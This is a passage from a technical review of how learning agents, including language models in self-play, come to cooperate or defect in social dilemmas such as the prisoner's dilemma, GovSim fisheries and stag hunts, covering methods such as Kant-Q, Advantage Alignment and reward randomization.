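Weng and Lee argue that cooperation fell because one network can't keep cooperative and defective behaviour apart while it absorbs the exploration noise of 900 agents. They argue against incentives as the cause because cooperation fell even when payoffs stayed the same, and against unstable learning because training converged. They also found that the network's hidden activity became less organised under strong exploration.

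Limited network capacity is unlikely to have caused the decline in cooperation. Five bits allow only 32 inputs, so a table with 64 values could represent every policy the agents could follow. The network has 770 weights, and larger hidden layers did not prevent the decline. Because there are only 32 inputs, the maps of hidden activity show at most 32 distinct points for each trained network. The clustering measure for these points rose at intermediate exploration, while cooperation was already falling.

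All the agents use the same network at the same temperature. The memory holds 90,000 records and gains 900 at every step, so it covers only the last 100 steps. The agents therefore don't send the network conflicting signals from different stages of learning, contrary to what Weng and Lee suggest.

Incentives are harder to rule out, because exploration changes them even if the payoff matrix stays fixed. In this game, defecting earns exactly D more than cooperating in the current step, whatever the neighbours do. An agent gains from cooperating only if its neighbours respond to it later. In principle, if every agent defected whenever any of its five bits showed a defection, cooperation would be an equilibrium for discount factors above D/(1 + D). That threshold is 0.29 for the strongest dilemma tested, and the experiments used 0.99. But under that rule, one random defection would spread to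 the whole grid within 30 steps. More forgiving rules survive accidents better but deter defection less. If neighbours act mostly at random, defection is the best response.

The simulations by Bertrand and colleagues support this explanation. They use a table of eight values, which has no hidden layer that could degrade, yet cooperation still failed when exploration was too high.

The training signals don't settle the matter either. They let the network learn different values for early and late training, which would help if neighbours respond differently in the two periods and the incentives change as a result.

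The best evidence for Weng and Lee's account is that the network's estimated difference in value between cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero at high exploration. If defection were just the best response to neighbours who don't react, the difference at D = 0.25 should be about 0.25. But a difference close to zero also fits poorly with a population that has settled on defection, because at a temperature of 0.1, a difference of 0.01 would make agents choose the better action only about 52% of the time.

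In a further check, Weng and Lee say they removed the randomness from the agents' choices by setting the temperature to 1, but their formula makes choices more random at 1 than at 0.1. Training a 64-entry table on the same pooled experience would be a more useful test. If cooperation collapsed at the same levels of exploration, the hidden layer could not be the cause.

### Language models that play their own copies

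Language models start with an advantage over these small learners because their earlier training has already given them some cooperative habits. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether those habits survive reinforcement learning. They used self-play to train a small set of weights added to Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Their basic method plays a group of games from the same starting conditions and makes a move more likely if the rewards that follow it are higher than the average in the other games. Each player learned from its own rewards.

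One of their games was the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, repeated for ten rounds with a discount factor of 0.9. The researchers removed the game's name and called the actions A and B, so that the models could not rely on descriptions of it in their training data. All the models started out earning more than they would from mutual defection, but drifted towards greedy play during training. Piche and colleagues found no difference when the number of rounds was random, so the drift probably doesn't come from having a known last round, which gives players a reason to defect in that round, then in the one before, and so on.

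The discount factor was well above the reciprocity threshold, but an individual learner benefits from cooperating only if its partner reacts strongly to defection. Suppose both players usually cooperate, and one defection makes the partner less likely to cooperate in the next round only. Defecting then gains 2 now and loses 2.7 times the drop in that probability, so a player gains overall by defecting unless the drop exceeds 74 percentage points. A model that usually cooperates but reacts less strongly than this will be exploited by its copy, which learns to defect.

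Piche and colleagues also designed a bargaining game called Trust-and-Split. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the one with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values it at 1. They exchange messages and then state how many coins they want. If their requests total more than ten, they receive shares in proportion to their requests. Each player earns an average of 50 per round if the coins always go to the player who values them more, and 27.5 if both always demand all ten.

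The researchers compared individual rewards, summed rewards and a third method, Advantage Alignment, in this game, using a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Summed rewards turn the pooled update into the common-policy gradient (see the previous section). The average rewards per round were as follows.

| Training method | Against its own copy | Against an agent trained on individual rewards |
|---|---|---|
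| Individual rewards | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 (the other gets 50.6) |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 (the other gets 30.0) |

With individual rewards, the models accurately reported their hands to each other but then demanded all the coins. With summed rewards, they cooperated almost perfectly with their copies but were easy to exploit. A policy that plays only with cooperative copies of itself never has to learn how to deal with a greedy partner.

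Developers of language-model teams sometimes choose a shared reward. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system that trains every agent on one collective score, without estimating each agent's contribution. The agents work on a common task, so the system's success doesn't show what selfish agents would do.

Advantage Alignment leaves each agent with its own goal but builds reciprocity into the update. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the average for that point in the game. Ordinary training gives agent 1 credit equal to its own advantage $A^1_t$. Advantage Alignment gives it

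$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^1_k,$$

where $A^2_t$ is the other agent's advantage and β sets the strength of the added term. If agent 1 has recently done well, the sum is positive and actions that help its partner get extra credit. If it has done badly, those actions lose credit.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way earned about 2.96 per round with their copies, close to the maximum of 3, and they defected against a partner who always defected. Without the added term, they earned 1.0. Two of eight runs in Trust-and-Split ended in greedy play. All three runs with the same settings on a model called Olmo broke down and produced malformed text.

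The choice of training partners also matters. In half of the Advantage Alignment games, the opponent was an older version of the policy, but every run without the added term still became greedy. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce cooperation if the partners are more diverse. The agents learn to adapt to a partner during a game, which lets the partner pressure them into concessions. When each side can pressure the other in this way, they end up cooperating. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), however, language models steered their opponents' learning towards cooperation in some repeated games but exploited them in others, including the standard prisoner's dilemma.

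### High profits without reciprocity

Most of these experiments judge cooperation by the rewards that agents earn, but agents can earn cooperative rewards for other reasons. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for reciprocity directly. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared the other seller's behavior in the two markets. Cooperation between sellers in this setting is collusion, which makes customers pay more.

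Tran and Yu trained small language models, mainly one with 0.6 billion parameters, on their own profits. In self-play, the model learned to add a fixed markup to its costs. Its prices were close to the competitive level and did not change when a rival cut its price by 10%. The model did not learn to punish its rival in any self-play run. A copy of the model rarely undercuts it systematically, so self-play gave the model no incentive to make its price depend on its rival's.

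In a trading game, self-play produced profits as high as a cartel's, but the agents had only learned to place an order equal to a number in their prompt. They did not react when their rival traded more aggressively, and they placed the same orders when no rival was present.

The researchers also trained the pricing model against two scripted rivals and then paired each trained policy with its own copy. The first rival copied the model's last price, and the model learned to keep prices high. Two copies of this policy later earned 1.50 times the competitive profit, but neither reacted to a price cut, so either could have gained by undercutting the other. The second rival regularly cut its price, and the model learned to match the cuts. Two copies of this policy earned 1.49 times the competitive profit, and each matched a 10% cut in full, which made the cut unprofitable. Only four of nine training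 runs produced pairs that could enforce high prices in this way, and cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

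## Can an agent learn by asking what everyone should do?

An agent can learn the best common action from experience if it updates its estimates only when all agents have acted alike. Kant-Q, the algorithm from Bharadwaj and colleagues, does this and learns to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary Q-learners defect. It assumes that the others will make the same choice, so an agent that chooses differently can exploit it. Other methods let agents judge how similar they are before relying on that similarity.

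### How Kant-Q learns

Kant-Q keeps a table the same size as an ordinary Q-learner's, but Q(s, a) is the value of everyone taking action a in state s, not just the agent.

Each agent has its own table, filled with random values at the start. A step of learning goes as follows:

1. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value for the current state. With probability ε, it picks an action at random.
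2. It observes its own reward, the next state and a match bit, which is 1 if every agent took the same action and 0 otherwise.
3. If the match bit is 1, the agent updates the entry for that state and action. If the bit is 0, it leaves the table alone.

The update itself is the usual one for Q-learning:

$$Q(s, a) \leftarrow (1 - \alpha)\, Q(s, a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \right].$$

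The step size α shrinks each time the agent updates that entry. The agent never sees the other agents' rewards, tables or individual actions.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector still receives 5, but the match bit is 0, so the agent never records the 5 in its table. It learns only from rounds in which both players got 3 or both got 1. With γ = 0.9, cooperating forever is worth 30, so the value of cooperating approaches 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30 and the value of defecting approaches 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28. The agent therefore cooperates.

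### Why the tables converge

The original game has a corresponding single-agent decision problem with the same states and actions, where taking action a has the effect that everyone taking a has in the game. Whenever the match bit is 1, the reward and next state that a Kant-Q agent observes are a random sample from this problem. The other agents affect how often it gets such a sample, but not the average value it learns from.

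Bharadwaj and colleagues can therefore use the standard convergence theory for Q-learning. Applying the exact, noise-free update to two different tables multiplies the largest gap between them by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 repetitions reduce the gap to less than 1% of its original size. Because the gap always shrinks, only one table can stay unchanged under the update. A 1994 theorem by Tsitsiklis proves that the noisy version converges to that table, provided that the agents keep updating every entry and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Since all agents in a symmetric game face the same single-player problem, their tables converge to the same values.

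The best policy in the single-player problem is also a simple Kantian equilibrium, because one policy is better than another in that problem exactly when each player gets more if everyone follows it. A finite single-player problem always has a best deterministic policy, so every symmetric Markov game with finitely many states and actions has such an equilibrium.

Agents can still miscoordinate forever if two common actions are equally good, because small errors in the tables may lead one agent to prefer the first and another to prefer the second. If each state has a single best common action, all agents settle on it after a finite time.

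### Exploring together

Convergence can take impractically long, because the agents must happen to choose the same action before they can learn about it. If none of the N agents favours an action, they all try it at once with probability (ε/m)^N, where m is the number of actions. With two agents, two actions and ε = 0.5, this is 1 in 16. With eight actions, it is about 1 in a million for five agents and 1 in 10^241 for 200 agents.

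Bharadwaj and colleagues solve this by giving all agents the same random seed before training. Each agent runs its own copy of the random number generator and takes the action it produces, so the agents always act alike without exchanging anything during play. Every step therefore updates the tables. After a fixed number of steps, the agents stop exploring and follow their tables. The number of steps needed grows very slowly with the number of agents.

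When agents share their exploration, the match bit is always 1 and therefore redundant. Ordinary independent Q-learners with the same seed would make the same updates as Kant-Q and learn the same policy. The two self-play Q-learners in the previous section learned to cooperate for a similar reason. The match bit matters when agents explore separately, because it keeps the rewards of defecting alone out of the Q-table.

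### Results in two games

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Bharadwaj and colleagues let two agents explore independently for 300,000 steps with ε = 0.5. The state was the previous round's pair of actions. In all five runs, both Kant-Q agents learned to cooperate in every state, and their learned values came within 0.002 of the exact values. Independent Q-learners and Friend-Q agents learned to defect in every state. Friend-Q learns a value for every combination of actions and assumes that the other agents will choose whatever is best for the learner. Each Friend-Q agent therefore defects, expecting the other to cooperate, and both receive a reward of 1. Q-learners that received the average of the two rewards cooperated.

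The second game was a fishery from GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* to test whether language models can manage a shared resource. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches, and the remaining stock then doubles, up to the lake's capacity. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the lake collapses for good. If the lake starts full, each agent can take 10 tons every month and the stock will still return to 100 tons.

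Taking more for one month leaves each agent worse off if everyone does it. With γ = 0.9, a steady 10 tons a month has a discounted value of 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 for each agent. If all five take 15 tons, the stock falls to 50 by the next month. If they then take nothing for a month to let it recover and return to 10 tons, the value for each agent is only 15 + 0 + 0.81 × 100 = 96.

Bharadwaj and colleagues rebuilt the fishery with eight possible catches, from 0 to 50 tons, and scaled the lake to the number of agents. They trained each method for a million steps and then tested it for 12 months, starting with a full lake. Equality in the table is one minus the Gini coefficient, so 1 means all agents caught the same amount.

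| Agents | Method | Months survived | Catch per agent (tons) | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Kant-Q, shared exploration | 12.0 | 120 | 1.00 |
| 5 | Kant-Q, independent exploration | 5.4 | 50 | 0.95 |
| 5 | Independent Q-learning | 1.0 | 20 | 0.90 |
| 5 | Friend-Q | 1.0 | 20 | 0.90 |
| 5 | Team reward, ε = 0.1 | 12.0 | 113 | 0.70 |
| 5 | Team reward, ε = 0.5 | 12.0 | 2 | 0.84 |
| 200 | Kant-Q, shared exploration | 12.0 | 120 | 1.00 |
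| 200 | Kant-Q, independent exploration | 1.0 | 20 | 0.61 |
| 200 | Independent Q-learning | 1.0 | 20 | 0.87 |
| 200 | Team reward, ε = 0.1 | 1.0 | 20 | 0.74 |
| 200 | Team reward, ε = 0.5 | 5.4 | 48 | 0.59 |

With shared exploration, Kant-Q found the exact optimum for both group sizes. The researchers did not run Friend-Q with 200 agents, because its table would need 8^200 entries per state.

The comparison favours Kant-Q, because only Kant-Q had shared exploration. Independent Q-learning would have matched Kant-Q's perfect score if given the same seed, so the fishery results mostly show the benefit of exploring together. Shared exploration could also wipe out the fish in a real fishery, because four of the eight catches empty even a full lake if everyone chooses them. Training then has to restart with new fish, so a designer would have to train the agents in a simulation first.

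### Why the team reward split the catch unequally

With five agents and ε = 0.1, agents trained on a team reward caught an average of 113 tons each, close to the maximum of 120, but some caught far more than others. The team reward depends only on the total catch, so training does not favour an equal split. Five agents who take 10 tons each earn the same reward as one who takes 50 while the other four take nothing.

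The separate tables also matter. If the five agents shared one table, they would all read the same entry for the current stock and ask for the same catch. The earlier result that a summed reward gives the common-policy gradient applies to agents that share one policy. Here each agent had its own table, so one could learn to fish heavily while another learned to hold back.

At ε = 0.5, the agents caught almost nothing when tested without exploration, probably because each had learned during training to make up for the others' random fishing. A random catch averages 21.25 tons. Four agents who choose at random half the time therefore request about 42.5 tons a month from exploration alone, out of a sustainable total of 50, so the best response is to fish very little.

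### What Kant-Q cannot learn

**Mixed policies.** Kant-Q compares only pure actions, but the best common policy sometimes randomises, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma with a reward of 7 for lone defection. If that reward is 8 and both players cooperate with probability p, each expects

$$3p^2 + 8p(1-p) + (1-p)^2 = 1 + 6p - 4p^2.$$

Each player's expected payoff is highest at p = 0.75, where it is 3.25. Kant-Q would learn to cooperate every time, which gives each player 3, because it discards every round in which only one player defects. Those rounds are what make randomising worthwhile.

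Occasional defection improves on full cooperation whenever T + S > 2R, where T is the payoff for lone defection, R for mutual cooperation and S for lone cooperation. Policy-gradient training on the summed reward can find the 0.75 policy because it adjusts probabilities directly.

Bharadwaj and colleagues prove that Kant-Q's solution is Pareto-efficient in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, meaning that no alternative makes one player better off without making another worse off. But the proof covers only pure actions, and in the modified game the mixed policy gives both players a higher payoff.

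Kant-Q requires all agents to see the same state, so that a common policy gives them all the same action. Tit-for-tat breaks this condition. If only one player defected in the last round, that player now cooperates and the other defects. The match bit is then 0, even though both players follow the same rule. To handle such cases, Kant-Q would need to compare whole policies, but its table has entries only for actions.

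Comparing outcomes in which everyone takes the same action may not be useful if agents have different abilities or interests. Roemer defines other Kantian equilibria for this case, but Kant-Q does not learn them.

**Defectors.** Suppose a trained Kant-Q agent, with values of 30 for cooperating and 28 for defecting, meets a player who always defects. When the agent cooperates, it gets 0, but the match bit is 0, so it learns nothing. When it explores by defecting, the match bit is 1, and the update leaves the value of defecting at 28. The agent keeps cooperating forever while its opponent collects 5 per round. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest testing whether the other agents are also Kantian and switching to the best response if they are not.

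### The universalization prompt in GovSim

Language models can consider what would happen if everyone did something, without having learned to do so from rewards. In the original GovSim experiments, five copies of a model privately chose their catches each month, saw what the others had taken and then talked. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the fishery and two equivalent games, one about grazing sheep and one about river pollution. The best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for all 12 months in 53% of runs, while most models exhausted it almost immediately.

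The researchers then added a sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the resource would shrink the next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. Among models that had not already reached 12 months, this increased survival by an average of 4 months.

The prompt combines a moral idea with the answer to a calculation. Most models seemed to need that answer, because they picked a sustainable catch at most 30% of the time when Piatti and colleagues asked them to choose one without any group discussion. The prompt might therefore have helped mainly by giving them the limit.

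A replication by Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, gives some support to this explanation. They ran the fishery three times per setting, with several of the original models and some new ones.

| Model | Months survived, without → with prompt | Catch per agent, without → with prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1 → 1 | 33 → 20 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 → 6.7 | 27 → 51 |
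| Llama-3-8B | 2 → 12 | 23 → 66 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 → 12 | 29 → 89 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 → 12 | 20 → 120 |
| GPT-4o | 12 → 12 | 71 → 116 |

GPT-4o already kept the fish from dying out without the prompt, but it fished too little. With the prompt, it caught 63% more. A warning about everyone's greed would be unlikely to make a cautious agent take more fish, but the exact limit would. A more direct test would give some agents the limit without mentioning what everyone does, and ask others to consider what everyone does without giving them the limit.

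Wording also had a large effect without any universalization prompt. Curvo and colleagues turned the fishery into a mathematically equivalent game about housemates who have to clear rubbish. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B had emptied the lake within two months, but they lasted all 12 months in the rubbish game. These models are all old by now, so the results are only weak evidence of how current models would manage a lake.

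Unlike Kant-Q agents, language models can respond to someone who breaks the pattern. Piatti and colleagues added a selfish newcomer to a group of four GPT-4o agents after three months. In one run, the newcomer first took a large catch, then took less after the others objected. But the share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53% to 33%.

### Cooperating only with similar agents

An agent is harder to exploit if it cooperates only with agents that resemble it. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies players who, before they act, see a single number that is a noisy measure of how different their policies are. Each player has a threshold and cooperates if the number is at or below it.

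In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating gives the other player 3, and defecting gives oneself 1. The measured difference is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, the measured difference never exceeds them, so both players always cooperate and get 3 each.

Now suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.9. The gap of 0.1 raises both measurements. This player now defects 20% of the time, partly because of its lower threshold and partly because of the gap. The other player defects 10% of the time because of the gap. The first player gains 0.2 from its own defections and loses 0.3 from the other's, so it ends up with 2.9. Cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium, because neither player gains by changing its own policy when a change would make it look less similar.

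Mutual defection remains an equilibrium too, and learners tend to converge to it. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation gave −1 and mutual defection −5. The networks took turns learning the best response to each other. In all 26 runs from random starting weights, at least one player scored below −5, and the average was −5.26.

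The researchers then added a first stage in which each network trained against both its own copy and random opponents. Training against a copy applies the universalization test, and training against random opponents teaches the network to defect when the measured difference is large. After this stage, 26 of 28 runs settled on partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all runs was about −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully at the end of the first stage but less once they began to respond to each other. Training against random opponents also prepares a network poorly for a trained policy that looks similar but still defects.

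### Between one agent and everyone

Similarity can also be a matter of degree. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) defines an equilibrium that combines the two ways of valuing a change. With u(y, x) as the return of an agent that uses y while the others use x, a policy x is a similarity equilibrium if it is the choice of y that maximises

$$(1 - b)\, u(y, x) + b\, u(y, y).$$

The weight b, which ranges from 0 to 1, can be read as the chance that the other player will make the same change. At b = 0 the result is a symmetric Nash equilibrium, and at b = 1 it is the Kantian answer.

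For the standard prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, let x and y be probabilities of cooperation. Setting the derivative with respect to y to zero at y = x gives

$$x = \frac{4b - 1}{1 + b}.$$

Players always defect if b is at most 1/4, and always cooperate if b is at least 2/3. Between these values they randomise, and at b = 0.5, for instance, they cooperate two-thirds of the time. Two agents can therefore cooperate fully without being perfect copies, but each has to expect a fairly strong link between its own choice and the other's.

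### Agents that predict themselves

The similarity weight and the difference measure both come from outside the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes idealised agents that work out the link for themselves. Such an agent considers many possible "universes", each describing how both the agent and its surroundings behave. It gives each universe a probability and revises these probabilities after every observation and every action of its own.

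The agent can therefore learn something about other agents from its own actions. If it thinks that its opponent may be an exact copy and it cooperates, it can rule out the universes in which both copies defect, so it becomes more confident that the opponent has cooperated. The agent follows evidential decision theory, evaluating each action by the rewards it should expect if it learned that it had taken that action. Causal decision theory counts only an action's effects, so it recommends defecting even against an exact copy, since neither player's choice causes the other's.

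In the standard prisoner's dilemma, let s be the agent's estimate of the probability that the other player makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 3s, and defecting has an expected payoff of s + 5(1 − s), so cooperating is better if s exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. The agent therefore cooperates with a known copy, for which s is 1, and defects against a stranger whose choice is unrelated to its own, whereas Kant-Q behaves as if s were always 1.

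Meulemans and colleagues argue that such agents should expect some similarity even before they have evidence of it. Their agents start with a prior that favours universes with short descriptions. A universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs, so it gets more weight.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, these agents learn to predict the world and themselves accurately, and each eventually plays nearly the best response to its own beliefs. The main condition is that the agent gives some probability to the true universe from the start. This is hard to satisfy because the true universe contains the agent and others that are trying to predict it. The researchers construct a suitable set of universes, but it includes every computable one, so no real system could run the full calculation.

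Accurate predictions don't guarantee cooperation either. The agent's predictions become accurate for events that actually occur. If it always defects, it never observes what a similar agent would do when it cooperates, so it can keep believing that the other agent would defect.

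## Which equilibrium does symmetric learning reach in a stag hunt?

Agents that learn from their own rewards can reach only one equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma but two in the stag hunt, so the result in the stag hunt depends on the starting policy, the payoffs and the learning rule. When hunting stag alone carries a large penalty, these agents usually settle on hare, even though both would do better with stag. Learning from the summed reward leads to stag from many more starting policies, but not from all of them.

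### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two ways to compare equilibria. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) applies them to learning agents. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if at least one player earns more in it than in any other equilibrium and no player earns less. In the stag hunt from the first section, the payoff-dominant equilibrium is the one where every player hunts stag, which pays each player 4 instead of 1.

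Risk dominance depends on how much each player would lose by deviating from an equilibrium while the other player does not. The equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses risk-dominates the other. A player who deviates from the stag equilibrium gets 3 instead of 4, a loss of 1, so the product is 1 × 1 = 1. A player who deviates from the hare equilibrium gets −10 instead of 1, a loss of 11, so the product is 11 × 11 = 121. Hare is therefore risk-dominant.

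In a symmetric game with two actions, a simpler test is to check which action earns more on average against a partner who picks each action half the time. Here stag earns −3 and hare earns 2.

### How the starting policy decides the outcome

Suppose one player hunts stag with probability p and the other with probability q. The first player expects

$$u(p, q) = 4pq - 10p(1-q) + 3(1-p)q + (1-p)(1-q) = 12pq - 11p + 2q + 1.$$

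The derivative with respect to p is 12q − 11. When both players use the same policy, q = p, so the unilateral gradient is 12p − 11, which is positive only if p is above 11/12. A shared policy trained on individual rewards therefore learns to hunt stag if it starts out doing so more than about 92% of the time, and learns to hunt hare if it starts lower.

If both players change p together, each player's expected payoff is 12p² − 9p + 1. The common-policy gradient is 24p − 9, which is positive when p is above 3/8.

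| Starting p | Unilateral gradient | Common-policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −8.6, towards hare | −4.2, towards hare |
| 0.5 | −5, towards hare | +3, towards stag |
| 0.95 | +0.4, towards stag | +13.8, towards stag |

An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. If the starting value of p is chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the basin of stag covers 8% of the starting points under the unilateral gradient and 62.5% under the common-policy gradient.

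A policy that starts at p = 0.5 always learns stag under the common-policy gradient, however much a lone hunter loses. At p = 0.5, the gradient equals the payoff when both hunt stag minus the payoff when both hunt hare, because a small change in p has no first-order effect on how often the players choose differently. Under the unilateral gradient, the threshold for learning stag rises with the lone hunter's loss, from 11/12 at a loss of 10 to 101/102 at a loss of 100.

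Evaluating each small policy change as if both players made it still does not guarantee the better outcome. When both hunt stag with probability p = 0.2, each has an expected return of −0.32. If both hunted stag slightly more often, each would usually do so while the other hunted hare, and both would earn less. Their expected return falls until p reaches 3/8 and recovers to −0.32 only at p = 0.55. A search that takes larger steps could skip over this dip. If both players start by always hunting hare, they would have to move to more than 75% stag in a single step to gain anything.

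Kant-Q avoids the problem because it directly compares all agents choosing stag with all agents choosing hare. In the repeated game with γ = 0.9, it would value stag at 40 and hare at 37, whatever the agents did at the start, as long as they try each action together often enough.

### Agents that care about each other's rewards

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, asked how much it helps to make agents prosocial, meaning that each agent also values its partner's reward. Agent i learns from

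$$(1-\alpha)R_i + \alpha R_j,$$

where α is its level of prosociality. At α = 0 it is selfish, and at α = 1/2 it weighs both rewards equally. Two agents with α = 1/2 learn from the average reward, so if they share a policy, they follow the common-policy gradient.

In the stag hunt above, an agent prefers stag if its partner hunts stag with a probability above

$$p^* = \frac{11 - 13\alpha}{12}.$$

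This gives the same thresholds as before, 11/12 for a selfish agent and 3/8 at α = 1/2. Once α reaches 11/13, or about 0.85, stag is at least as good as hare whatever the partner does.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that making either player more prosocial enlarges the stag equilibrium's basin of attraction in every two-player, two-action stag hunt. In their model, each player holds a belief about how likely its partner is to hunt stag, chooses the better action given that belief, and updates the belief after seeing the partner's choice. If one player is prosocial enough, it always ends up hunting stag, and its partner learns to do the same.

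The theorem does not require a shared policy, so a designer who controls only one of two agents can use it. Suppose both players learn separately, taking small, exact gradient steps on p and q at the same speed. If both are selfish, p changes at rate 12q − 11 and q at rate 12p − 11. The sum p + q therefore grows, and the players reach stag, only if the sum starts above 22/12. The other results follow from replacing 11 with 4.5 in the rate for each player with α = 1/2.

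| Prosocial players (α = 1/2) | p + q must start above | Share of random starts that reach stag |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.83 | 1.4% |
| One | 1.29 | 25% |
| Both | 0.75 | 72% |

Peysakhovich and Lerer trained policy-gradient learners on a similar game that paid 2 for hunting together and 1 for foraging, and they varied the payoff for hunting alone. The gap between one and two prosocial agents was smaller here, with one helping almost as much as two, but neither one nor two guaranteed the good outcome. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that the size of the benefit depends on the payoffs and the learning rule.

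A single agent has less influence in a larger group. In an experiment with five agents on a network, each agent chose one action to play against all its neighbours. On a star network, making only the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group hunted. When every agent was linked to every other, one prosocial agent made little difference.

In the weak-link game, five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5. Each player receives a multiple of the lowest effort in the group, minus a penalty for their own effort. Everyone choosing 5 is the best equilibrium, but the agents coordinated poorly even when all were prosocial and the multiplier was high. Random starting policies probably explain much of this. If five players choose their efforts at random, the lowest averages about 0.57, so extra effort by one player usually raises nobody's reward.

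### Why grid worlds are harder

In a matrix game, hunting stag is a single action. In a longer game, it takes a series of moves, and agents that start by moving at random may seldom complete a joint hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer tested this on 5-by-5 grids, using neural networks that read the board:

- **Markov Stag Hunt.** A plant gives 1 point to the agent that steps on it. The stag gives both agents 5 points if they step on it together and costs a lone agent points. The stag moves towards the nearest agent.
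- **Harvest.** An agent can pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matures, when picking it gives both agents 2 points.
- **Escalation.** Both agents get a point each time they step onto a lit square together, and the next square then lights up. If one breaks the streak, the other pays a penalty that grows with the streak's length.

The researchers also trained agents on a version of Escalation built from the Atari game Pong. Prosocial rewards improved coordination in all four games, but helped least in Markov Stag Hunt and the riskiest versions of Harvest.

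Making one agent prosocial helped in Harvest but had little effect in Markov Stag Hunt. Agents moving at random in Harvest often come across mature plants, and if one agent learns to wait, the other can easily learn to do the same. In Markov Stag Hunt, the agent nearest the stag tends to run into it while its partner is elsewhere, so even a prosocial agent learns to avoid the stag. If both agents are prosocial, each also has a reason to prevent its partner from getting hurt.

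When Peysakhovich and Lerer changed the game so that the stag ran away, the agents never learned to hunt it, because they almost never stepped on it together by chance. The guarantee at p = 0.5 helps little here, because even the common-policy gradient can only reinforce behaviour that the agents sometimes try.

### Changing the rewards during training

Hunting stag together is already an equilibrium of the original game, so agents need different rewards only until they learn to do it reliably. After that, training on their individual rewards will keep them hunting stag. In the prisoner's dilemma, restoring the individual rewards would lead them back to defection.

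Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, use this property. They first prove a limit on what ordinary policy gradient can do when two players start with independent random policies. Let ε be a player's loss from leaving the stag equilibrium divided by its loss from leaving the hare equilibrium. If ε is below 1, the chance of reaching stag is at most

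$$\frac{2\epsilon + \epsilon^2}{1 + 2\epsilon + \epsilon^2}.$$

In the game above, ε is 1/11 and the bound is 23/144, or 16%, which is the chance that at least one player starts above 11/12. If both start below it, both learn hare. The exact calculation in the previous table gives only 1.4%, because one player starting above 11/12 is rarely enough for both to learn stag. Tang and colleagues also trained agents on stag hunts where a lone hunter lost between 5 and 100. The agents rarely reached stag, and did so even less often when the loss was larger.

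Their alternative, reward randomization, searches over rewards instead of starting policies:

1. The program draws several random reward functions for the same game.
2. It trains a pair of policies on each one.
3. It tests every pair in the original game and keeps the pair with the highest payoff.
4. If necessary, it trains that pair further on the original rewards.

In the matrix game, the program draws all four payoffs at random between −1 and 1. Tang and colleagues put the chance of finding stag in N draws at at least 1 − 0.6^N, or 99.4% for ten draws. Counting the cases gives a slightly lower figure. In a quarter of random games, the players learn to choose different actions. In the rest, they learn the same action, which is equally likely to be stag or hare. Each draw therefore finds stag with probability 3/8, which gives 99.1% for ten draws, however harsh the original game is. Ten fresh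 starts on the original rewards would succeed about 13% of the time if each had a 1.4% chance.

The third step compares what the players earn when they all follow each candidate policy, much as the universalization test does, so it can select stag even when no small change in policy would lead there.

The researchers then applied the method to Monster-Hunt, which closely resembles Markov Stag Hunt. Agents that catch the monster together get 5 points each, an agent that meets it alone loses 2, and an apple gives 2. The method trained pairs of agents with different values for these three rewards, and some pairs learned to stand together in a corner and wait for the monster. After further training on the original rewards, the agents learned to meet first and then approach the monster together, which caught it faster. Standard policy gradient, training on a shared reward and several exploration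 methods all found strategies that earned less reward.

In Agar.io, a video game in which players grow by eating smaller cells, another change to the rewards also worked better than sharing them. Two players can surround prey more easily if they stay close, but the larger player can then eat the smaller one. In the version with no penalty for losing mass, agents trained on the original rewards averaged 3.3. Removing the bonus for eating a partner raised this to 6.0, but removing the bonus and sharing all rewards raised it only to 5.1. When the agents trained without the bonus or shared rewards were trained further on the original rewards, their average rose to 8.9. These agents hunted together and took turns giving up part of their mass to each other.

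### Gifts between selfish agents

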